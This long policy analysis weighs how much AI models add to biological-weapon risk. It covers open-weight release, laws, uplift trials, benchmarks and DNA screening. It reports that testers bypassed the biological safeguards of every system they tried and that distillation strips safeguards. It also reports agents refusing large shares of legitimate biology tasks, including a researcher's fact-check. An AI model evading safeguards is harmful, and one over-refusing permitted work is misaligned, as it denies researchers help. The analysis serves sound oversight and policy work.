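But small increases can compound. If every developer allowed itself to add 5% to the risk from the best existing open models with each release, the risk would more than double after 15 such releases. This could happen without anyone breaking the rule, whether the releases came from one company or 15.

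OpenAI's High threshold set an absolute limit on risk, which a test of marginal risk alone lacks. Because gpt-oss was judged to pass both tests, the company did not have to choose between them. The choice gets harder once other open models have crossed the threshold, since a new model could then be dangerous in absolute terms and still add almost no risk. OpenAI could hardly release a model it had rated High, but a competitor that considered only marginal risk could.

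Measured marginal risk also depends on when a model is released. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier, before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, the same model would have counted as a larger increase in risk. A developer can therefore reduce its measured marginal risk by waiting for a rival to release first, and the rival can do the same by citing the developer's previous model. To prevent this, companies could agree to cap the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

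### How far behind are open models?

If SecureBio's estimate of a four-month lag holds for biology, some open models probably caught up before the end of 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High. The developers of those open models would then have had as much reason for caution as OpenAI did, but far fewer ways to act on it. This would not prove that their models could help a novice make a weapon, because OpenAI's rating was precautionary.

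The four-month gap is for general capability, and the gap in biology could be wider. Open models generally trailed the leading closed ones in Cai and colleagues' protein-design tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored low in Wang and colleagues' test before it was given tools. Neither study removed the open models' refusals or retrained them, so an attacker might get better performance from these models.

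The short lag between closed and open models limits what restrictions on closed models can achieve. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This may be too pessimistic about the near term. The scientists in Anthropic's cases went to considerable trouble to reach Claude when they could have downloaded an open model, so they apparently valued Claude's lead or its convenience. Still, a company that restricts a new biological ability should expect the restriction to provide protection for months rather than years.

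Some open-model developers may be shortening the lag through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi), of distilling Claude without permission. It found in its own research that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies, so outside confirmation would be valuable. If the finding is right, a biology classifier cannot prevent these abilities from spreading, because distillation can happen through questions about coding or logic. Limiting who can use the strongest model would help more. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which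 it does not offer to the general public.

### When is withholding weights worth the cost?

COVID-19 killed roughly 30 million people. If publishing a model that significantly helps amateurs make biological weapons raised the annual chance of an equally deadly pandemic by a third of a percentage point, it would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that is a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Open release would be justified on economic grounds only if it raised world output by something like 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model only through a company's servers. That seems unlikely, so on these assumptions the developer should keep the weights private.

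The result is sensitive to the first number. Righetti's main scenario, which involves a similar level of help, adds about 12,000 deaths a year. That figure is a median, and the mean would be higher, but using it directly would cut the cost to between $12 billion and $120 billion. The calculation also assumes that good safeguards would remove most of the risk from a closed model and that no equivalent open model exists. If one does, withholding another saves far fewer lives.

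People who worry more about losing control of much more powerful AI systems can accept the estimate of 100,000 deaths and still favour release. Outside researchers can retrain an open model and examine its inner workings, which may help them learn how to control later systems. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. If the chance of an AI takeover is around 30% and a takeover would kill half of humanity, lowering that chance by even a hundredth of a percentage point would save about 400,000 lives in expectation.

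This argument depends on an effect that nobody can measure. Deaths from misuse are also uncertain, but they would follow from a fairly direct chain of events. The benefit arises only if open weights improve safety research and that research changes what happens years later. Much safety research uses small models, so publishing the largest ones may add little. Companies could also give outside researchers supervised access to the weights or to a helpful-only version. This would provide many of the same benefits without giving the model to everyone, which would considerably weaken the case for publication.

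The argument for publishing also stops applying once a model can substantially speed up the development of new weapons or of AI itself, because publishing it could then increase the dangers that open research is supposed to reduce. Below that level, whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks depends partly on other defences. A developer that wants to publish a capable model has good reason to remove virology from the training data and campaign for more thorough screening of DNA orders. Both measures would lower the expected number of deaths while preserving most of the model's value to safety researchers.

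## Which assumptions are built into laws and government policy?

Lawmakers have mostly let AI companies decide how dangerous their models are. They require companies to test models and set thresholds but often say little about which assumptions the tests should use, so a company's own assumptions can acquire legal force. The main texts are the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025).

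| | Model | Safeguards | User | Tools | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code** | The most advanced, least protected and most widely used versions | Removed for some tests, attacked in others | The attacker in a scenario the company writes | Those the company plans, or knows people use with similar models | None set for the main tests |
| **SB 53 and RAISE Act** | General models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Not specified | Not specified | Included if the model materially contributed to the harm | Public sources other than AI models |
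| **AI Action Plan** | Frontier models | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### The EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include helping people carry out biological attacks. Companies can comply by following the EU's Code of Practice or in another way. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

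The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring all three kinds of estimate. Its definition of a model includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Testers should have a helpful-only version where appropriate. They must match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could achieve, and test the model with tools like those people are expected to use with it.

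However, the company decides which attackers are relevant when it writes the attack scenarios. A company that considered only novices with a chat window could argue that it had matched their skills without retraining the model. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation but mentions fine-tuning only as an example. It is much more exact about who might steal a model. Companies have to protect against a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A similar description of a biological attacker would make companies' results easier to compare.

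The rule on tools has a similar gap. It requires a company to consider software it plans to connect to its model and software it knows people use with similar models. This would cover OpenAI's own plugin for biological databases, but might not cover an agent that someone outside the company builds around a specialised design tool.

The Code partly makes up for these gaps by requiring a safety margin to account for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguard failures. Companies also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. This spares them from inventing precise figures, but two companies could use the same word for very different risks.

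Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, twice as long as METR had to review Mythos 5.1. The rules can also be used to judge companies outside the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's rules with the published methods of eight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

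One exemption in the Code relies on marginal risk. A company does not have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the more capable one instead. This is reasonable while open-weight models are fairly harmless, but if they become dangerous, the exemption will also cover dangerous closed models.

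### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect a year later, after amendments that the governor signed in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws share most of their definitions. Both concern the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon.

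The laws' threshold of fifty casualties is much lower than the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's model, so the laws also cover attacks with agents that do not spread between people. But neither law specifies how probable the harm must be before a company has to treat the risk as material. It is also unclear whether "expert-level assistance" includes saving a trained biologist time, which may be an important part of the risk from models such as Mythos 5.

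Neither law specifies whether companies should assess a model with its safeguards on. But both define deployment to include letting others modify the model, so a company that published its weights could hardly ignore what people might do after removing the model's refusals.

The laws are clearer about what a model's output should be compared with. They exclude information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a general AI model. A company can therefore cite a textbook as an existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. This differs from the marginal comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss, and it prevents companies from justifying each new release by citing the previous one. The exclusion may also be narrower than it looks, because a chatbot can use only public facts to explain why a particular experiment failed,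 and that explanation is unlikely to exist anywhere else.

Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would leave out gpt-oss. OpenAI used about 2.1 million processor-hours to train the larger version. If each processor ran at roughly 10^15 operations a second, close to its top speed for common training arithmetic, the total was about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the laws' threshold and also below 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. OpenAI considered this model worth retraining as an attacker would, but the amount of computing used to train it would not alone have brought it under either law or the EU's presumption.

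Biological AI models are even less likely to be covered, because the state laws require a model to be both very large and designed for general use, and a specialised protein-design tool is neither. The California legislature acknowledged that smaller models might become dangerous and might then require further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027.

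For the models they cover, the laws mainly make companies keep their own commitments. Large developers have to publish a framework with their thresholds, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. In New York, a developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This makes a company's commitments more credible but also gives it a reason to keep them vague. Anthropic could still apply a weaker burden of proof to CB-2 than to CB-1.

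The laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. For biology, an incident generally means somebody has already been hurt. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 do not seem to meet this definition, so a company could probably keep such cases quiet. The EU Code includes a duty to look for patterns in near misses, but that duty is also tied to investigating serious incidents. Governments may therefore learn little from these reports until it is too late to prevent an attack.

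### Federal testing in the United States

The AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones. It did not specify what kind of attacker testers should assume or whether they should remove safeguards. It also encouraged the release of open-weight models, for which these two assumptions matter most.

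In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as covering hacking abilities. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it covers biology or whether testers get helpful-only models.

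OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Biosecurity is one of the risks it mentions. But Raj Panjabi notes in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

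The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Federal tests can settle disputes between companies and their critics only if both sides believe that politics did not influence the results.

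### Advisory reports and British tests

Two advisory reports give different impressions of the danger partly because they examined different technology. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by the US National Academies, focused on existing biological AI models. It concluded that these tools could help design individual molecules but could not design an entirely new virus, and that the data needed to train a model to do so did not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* looked at general-purpose models and gave more weight to possibilities that testing could not exclude. It noted that several companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

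Both reports could be right, since inventing a virus and copying a known one are different problems. The National Academies' conclusion also applies only to the tools that existed at the time. About six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had started from a known virus, and the new viruses posed no threat to people, so the work did not overturn the conclusion, but it showed how quickly such an assessment can need updating. The National Academies had anticipated this by recommending an "if-then" approach, in which the government watches for particular datasets and abilities and reassesses the risk when they appear.

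The UK's AI Security Institute has tested both models' capabilities and their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for producing a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet. This effect is much larger than the one Active Site found in the laboratory, but it concerns written plans, not laboratory work. The institute also got around the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting around those against biological misuse took its experts about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The worst case therefore remained possible, but fewer people would have had the skill and patience to reach it.

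Such tests depend on companies' cooperation. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so access did not end completely, but the episode shows how easily a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement.

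### The order to restrict Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within four days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards. The fear was that people could then use the models' hacking abilities. SecureBio writes that the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

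Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It disabled them for everyone, probably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality, and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). The company said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026).

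By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained its decision and that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. It is therefore hard to know how much of the decision was about the safeguards. SecureBio adds that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

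If the reports are right, officials found a way around the safeguards and then treated the models as though they had none, which is a worst-case assumption. That can be a sensible precaution, but officials did not publish how much skill the bypass required, or what the models would have added to an attacker's existing tools. Without that information, nobody could judge whether the order was proportionate or what Anthropic had to fix.

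SecureBio considers the episode a warning about what could happen when a model reaches dangerous biological capability. In cybersecurity, experts had discussed the relevant milestones for years, and testers can often check directly whether a model's attack works. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, so a dangerous ability is more likely to emerge gradually than at a clear threshold. An official under time pressure could find evidence that would seem to justify almost any decision, from an immediate ban based on Mythos Preview's virology scores to doing nothing based on the Active Site trial.

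The Fable order was disruptive, but the government reversed it in under three weeks, and a short, mistaken shutdown would do far less harm than a pandemic. Officials were not necessarily wrong to act quickly. The stronger criticism is that they had not agreed in advance on what evidence would justify a shutdown or what would end it.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models for testing and addressed the risks found would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also proposes standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and a national system that would, by default, block unverified users from advanced biological capabilities. Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems against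 safety benchmarks.

Standard tests would make it much easier to compare companies, which currently use different methods. But SecureBio makes and runs biological tests, so it stands to benefit from more testing. Protection from lawsuits could also do harm if the tests were too easy or measured only written answers. SecureBio acknowledges that better tests would not settle who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold, or what should happen next.

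Panjabi wants governments to prepare for AI by pairing each warning sign with an action, as his team did for bird flu. In 2023, H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and did not escalate.

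| Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|
| **Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement** | Independent experts test models before release |
| **Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory** | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
| **AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work** | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers |

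These signs are closer to real harm than a test score is. All three concern what people do with AI, so using them would avoid a panic over a model that answers questions well but helps nobody in the laboratory. However, they might come late. A worst-case test can give a warning before release, while Panjabi's second sign would appear only when somebody was already trying to obtain the material.

Some of the actions would also have to be taken before the signs appear. Without watermarks or some other way to trace designs, a supplier might not know that AI had produced a sequence, so the second sign could pass unnoticed. Independent testing would help reveal the first sign. "Substantially reduces" has no agreed measure, unlike sustained transmission. Officials could make it more precise by naming a result in advance, such as a certain rise in beginners' success rate in a repeat of the Active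 Site trial.

### DNA synthesis screening

Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening can stop an attacker whether they got help from an ordinary chatbot, a retrained open-weight model or an agent with design software, because they may still need physical DNA.

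For this reason, the value of screening depends less on which estimate of AI's abilities is right. In Righetti's formula, AI mainly raises the laboratory success rate, while screening lowers the real-world success rate. If screening halved the real-world rate for everyone, the annual risk of an epidemic would fall from 0.15% to 0.075% in his baseline and from 1.0% to 0.5% in his main AI scenario. The risk halves in both cases, but the absolute reduction is almost seven times as large in the AI scenario.

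AI could weaken this protection by helping people evade screening, an ability that SecureBio lists as improving. Mythos Preview did not reach the benchmark on Anthropic's DNA screening test, but later models might do better. Screening is therefore not completely independent of the estimates, and suppliers will have to keep testing it against new models.

Screening also has gaps unrelated to AI. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* points to suppliers that do not screen, orders divided among several companies, and insiders. A laboratory with its own synthesiser may not need a supplier. Screening also cannot stop someone who already has the agent, as the scientists in Anthropic's bird flu case probably did. A sequence unlike any known threat is harder to recognise, so screening is probably more reliable against copies of existing agents than against new designs.

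These gaps are a reason to combine screening with other defences. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends nine measures, including restricting some biological data and detecting misuse early. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The same month, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposed a plan covering screening, outbreak detection, tracing the source of an attack, and emergency response. Much of that work would also help against natural epidemics, so it would be useful even if the fears about AI proved exaggerated.

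American law lags behind the wide support for screening. The AI Action Plan called for institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for the government to enforce this rather than accept voluntary assurances. But according to the Belfer Center, existing federal rules do not bind every private supplier. The center recommends universal screening, mandatory reports when a customer fails the checks, and a central system that could detect an order split among suppliers. A bipartisan Senate bill would expand screening, but Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that it had not advanced since January.

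## Which estimate should a decision rest on?

People who have read the same tests and trials still disagree about how much current AI models add to the risk of a biological attack. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much practical skill beginners lack. Much of it is about who should have to prove their case and whether it would be worse to overestimate the risk or underestimate it, and no trial can settle those questions.

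### Are existing models already dangerous?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person through developing a biological weapon. They think companies miss this in their safety tests because the companies overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier and overlook how much AI can help both beginners and people with some skill.

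One argument against the tacit knowledge barrier is that people can put most of the know-how behind difficult technical work into words once they break it down into tasks such as obtaining materials, choosing between methods and finding out what went wrong. A good teacher can explain how to do these tasks, so a language model may be able to as well. Stephen Turner, a University of Virginia researcher with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, discusses this argument in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). He notes that if tacit knowledge is defined as knowledge that nobody can express, it stops being tacit as soon as somebody expresses it. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this inexpressible know-how remains.

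Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he learned largely from the internet and solved unexpected problems. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They then questioned three models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA.

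The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can carry out a dangerous technical project alone. But it is a single success, and people who try and fail rarely leave such a detailed record. The amateur in this case also succeeded without AI. If the internet is enough for such a person, the risk without AI is higher than many people assume, but AI can add less to it.

Brent and McKelvey got accurate answers from the models, but their conversations don't show what a beginner would have asked or done with the answers. The chatbots in the Active Site trial were newer, yet Rodriguez and colleagues found that they often gave beginners wrong advice about DNA assembly. Both findings could be right, because the tasks were different and Brent and McKelvey probably asked better questions than a beginner would. Their result is therefore closer to a worst-case estimate than to a current-model one,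 although anyone could use the models they tested.

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey warned that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to make a meaningful difference. The final version supports better benchmarks but adds that avoiding a catastrophe may take broader measures. If they are right, a government that waits for a conclusive trial is delaying its response to a danger that already exists.

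### Did policy get ahead of the evidence?

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research and came to almost the opposite conclusion. They found that the research did not support the popular concerns behind policies already under way. American and British government institutes were developing biological tests for AI models, and a White House order had set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

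The review found only four studies of whether chatbots help people plan attacks, and three of these involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. One had no internet-only group for comparison. The RAND and OpenAI trials, with 45 and 100 participants, found no significant benefit from chatbots. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying whether it was statistically significant. None of the studies tested whether better information led to success in later steps, such as obtaining materials or doing the laboratory work.

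Asking for evidence of danger before restricting research is reasonable. But trials this small could easily have missed a substantial effect, so their results were weak evidence of safety too. Peppin and colleagues accepted that later models might be different and wrote that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible. They described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

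Later trials have undermined their conclusion about information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices did much better on computer-based biology tasks with chatbots than with the internet alone, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview significantly helped biologists with doctorates write laboratory procedures. Their point that information is only one step towards an attack has held up better, since chatbots did not significantly increase the number of beginners who completed Active Site's laboratory sequence.

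An Amazon trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), also gives them some support. The researchers asked people with a little scientific education to plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with a model and another with an ordinary search engine. A third group used only the search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

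The researchers confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological weapons, although some model-assisted plans got ratings equivalent to expert instruction. A model can apparently explain a subject as well as an expert teacher without improving people's plans measurably more than searching would.

The trial may have exaggerated the benefit of revising a plan with the model, because nobody spent a second day revising without it and any improvement could have come from the extra time. This makes the lack of a confirmed benefit in biology somewhat more convincing. But the result does not rule out a benefit, and the participants had less training than the science graduates described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. The trial also measured written attack plans, so it provides no direct evidence about laboratory work.

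Peppin and colleagues' summary was fair for the models and studies of 2024, but it is out of date for knowledge and computer work. Their advice to study the whole path to an attack is still sound, but concentrating on models developed specifically for biology, as they also advised, is less sound now that general-purpose agents can operate many of those models for their users.

### From a test score to a risk

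*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of biosecurity tests, examines how far test results are from an estimate of real-world risk. A model's score could double without any change in who uses it, what they can do in a laboratory or whether they want to hurt anyone.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published in June 2025, supports Turner's concern. It examined the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that the most common were publicly described benchmarks, on which models had quickly reached very high scores. Even benchmarks designed to test practical laboratory skills left out many complications of real work.

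Benchmarks still have some value, though. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual tasks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The paper found that many tasks no longer provide useful information but that some still distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

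Benchmarks can show which abilities have changed, and a company can use that to decide what to study in slower trials with people.

### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to Righetti's essay for METR. By his count, four frontier models came out while it was running. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39-day programme and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Because these models arrived so late, the results mainly reflect models that were available when the trial began in June 2025.

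Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis nearly nine months later. By then, companies had released several more generations of models.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index shows how models' abilities have changed in the meantime. The index combines a model's results on several benchmarks, from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines, into a single score. SecureBio calculates it with the method Epoch AI uses for its general index of AI capabilities. The dashboard, launched with the index in June 2026, covers more than three years of models from nine companies. SecureBio reports that scores rise clearly across successive generations, even when it counts refusals as failures.

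Some newer models score lower on the index than older ones in the same family because they refuse to answer more questions. The index is therefore a useful guide to the overall trend but a poor substitute for a worst-case test of a particular model.

Individual test results suggest that progress has been uneven. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on its test about human pathogens and 53.2% on its test of rare expert knowledge. The previous summer, the retrained gpt-oss, which was roughly level with o3 across SecureBio's tests, had scored about 54% and 50%. If the tests did not change in between, scores rose by about 11 points on the pathogen test but only about three on the expert knowledge test.

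A trial can still be useful after its AI models are obsolete, because some of its results do not depend on them. The Active Site trial measured how often beginners succeed with only the internet, a rate experts had disagreed about widely. This rate should change much more slowly than AI models do. Righetti points out that if a later trial finds that AI raises success by 15 percentage points, having this baseline will make the result easier to interpret.

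### Using slow trials to check fast tests

Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, too little time for a long laboratory trial. Righetti proposes that they keep using benchmarks for each release while a separate programme runs in-depth trials about twice a year. Each trial could test several models, and researchers would use the results to check what the benchmark scores mean.

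For example, if average benchmark scores rose by 15 points between two trials while the benefit to beginners rose from almost nothing to 10 percentage points, a company would have reason to treat another 15-point rise as a warning. If scores rose but beginners gained nothing, the company would have reason to look for a better benchmark. Comparing the results with forecasts made before each trial would also show whether experts were getting better at predicting them.

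Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to running trials. Righetti considers it harder to find people who can run them well, particularly the day-to-day operations. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, slightly less than the estimated computing cost of training the larger gpt-oss model. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and LAB-Bench, another benchmark, $2.9 million. Benchmarks can be reused, but they lose much of their value once models outscore experts, often within months.

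Statistical power may be a bigger problem. At the Active Site internet group's success rate, a trial would need roughly 630 people, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Two small trials a year could produce a series of unclear results, so researchers would have to recruit more people, choose easier tasks or measure progress through individual steps. Even with clear results, three years of trials would provide only six data points for comparing benchmark scores with what people can do.

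Righetti recognises that his plan works only where companies can reverse their decisions. If a trial reveals a problem with a closed model, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The plan fails if the company has already published the weights, or if too much could go wrong before the next trial. To shorten that wait, he suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as models come out.

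He also thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed. Recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for a worrying result would have to delay its next release or leave the model without them while the engineers worked.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Safeguards that a company adds too early get in the way of useful research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a test of 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards, so researchers lost a lot of help with legitimate work to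 safeguards that did little to separate the two.

These results look worse than BioTIER's, probably because research tasks contain much more technical detail that might look suspicious. SecureBio suggests that a better definition of the line between dangerous and harmless knowledge could reduce mistaken refusals, but many biologists work close to that line every day.

Refusals can also obstruct people working on biosecurity. Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, which covers topics such as how people evade DNA screening. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused, so he checked the paper himself.

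False alarms can also make people less willing to believe the next warning, especially if a company says that a model is dangerous and a trial then finds that it gives beginners little help. If the company says only that it cannot rule out the danger, its claim is weaker but easier to defend after such a result. It should also say what evidence would lead it to relax the safeguards.

Acting early also lets companies learn from real users which harmless requests their safeguards block and correct those mistakes before an emergency, which partly offsets these drawbacks. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports this, since the company narrowed its very broad launch safeguards within about two months.

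A company that acts too late risks a much rarer but far larger harm, and it may get no warning of its mistake. Even if the model were dangerous, an epidemic would be unlikely in any one year, so a year without one is very weak evidence that waiting was safe. Adding a classifier after an epidemic began would not stop it.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A simple inequality shows how these errors can be weighed against each other. A precaution is worth taking if:

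p × h × t > c

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous without the precaution, and h is the average harm it would cause each month if so. t is the number of months of exposure the precaution would prevent, and c is the cost of the precaution, including any research it blocks.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause an average of $1 billion of harm a month. This average combines many months without an attack with a very small chance of a disaster. Results from the next trial are due in six months. Safeguards take six months and $60 million to build, and once built they cost $50 million a month in blocked research and other losses. Delaying an open release also costs $50 million a month. People would use the model for three years after its release.

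| Precaution | Exposure prevented | Cost | Worth taking if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use finished safeguards on a closed model until the trial reports** | 6 months | $300 million | 5% |
| **Build safeguards now, so they are ready when the trial reports** | 6 months | $60 million | 1% |
| **Delay an open release until the trial reports** | 36 months | $300 million | About 0.8% |

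The company should start building safeguards at a much lower probability of danger than it would require to switch them on. This supports Righetti's advice, but the conclusion depends on how long the safeguards take to build. If engineers could build them in one month for the same $60 million, building early would prevent only one month of exposure and would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 6%.

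Delaying the open release costs the same as using safeguards on the closed model for six months, but could prevent six times as much exposure. The company can therefore justify the delay at about a sixth of the probability of danger it would need to justify the safeguards.

The figures are invented. If the harm were only $100 million a month, all the thresholds in the table would be ten times as high. But their order would stay the same, because it depends only on the costs and the number of months, so the calculation is better for comparing precautions than for finding the exact probability at which to act.

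It also assumes that the precautions would prevent all the harm and that the trial would produce a clear result. If attackers could get half as much help from another open model, a safeguard would prevent only half the harm, and the probability needed to justify it would double. A delay is worth less if the trial's result is likely to be as uncertain as Active Site's.

Peppin and colleagues' demand for evidence makes most sense for expensive precautions that a company could add quickly later. It makes less sense for cheap precautions that take a long time to prepare, or for irreversible decisions. In those cases, the possibility that Brent and McKelvey are right may be enough reason to act.

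### Matching the estimate to the decision

The right estimate for a decision depends on who will use the model, how long the consequences will last and how easily someone can correct a mistake.

| Decision | Most useful estimate | Evidence that should not settle it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a model's weights** | The worst case after retraining, with good tools | A trial in which ordinary users gain little |
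| **Offer a closed model to the public** | Regular trials with people, with faster tests between them | A high benchmark score |
| **Give vetted users more access** | What trained people can do with the model and their usual software | A trial with beginners |
| **Invest in defences that take years to build** | The trend in abilities and a range of possible futures | Any result for one model |

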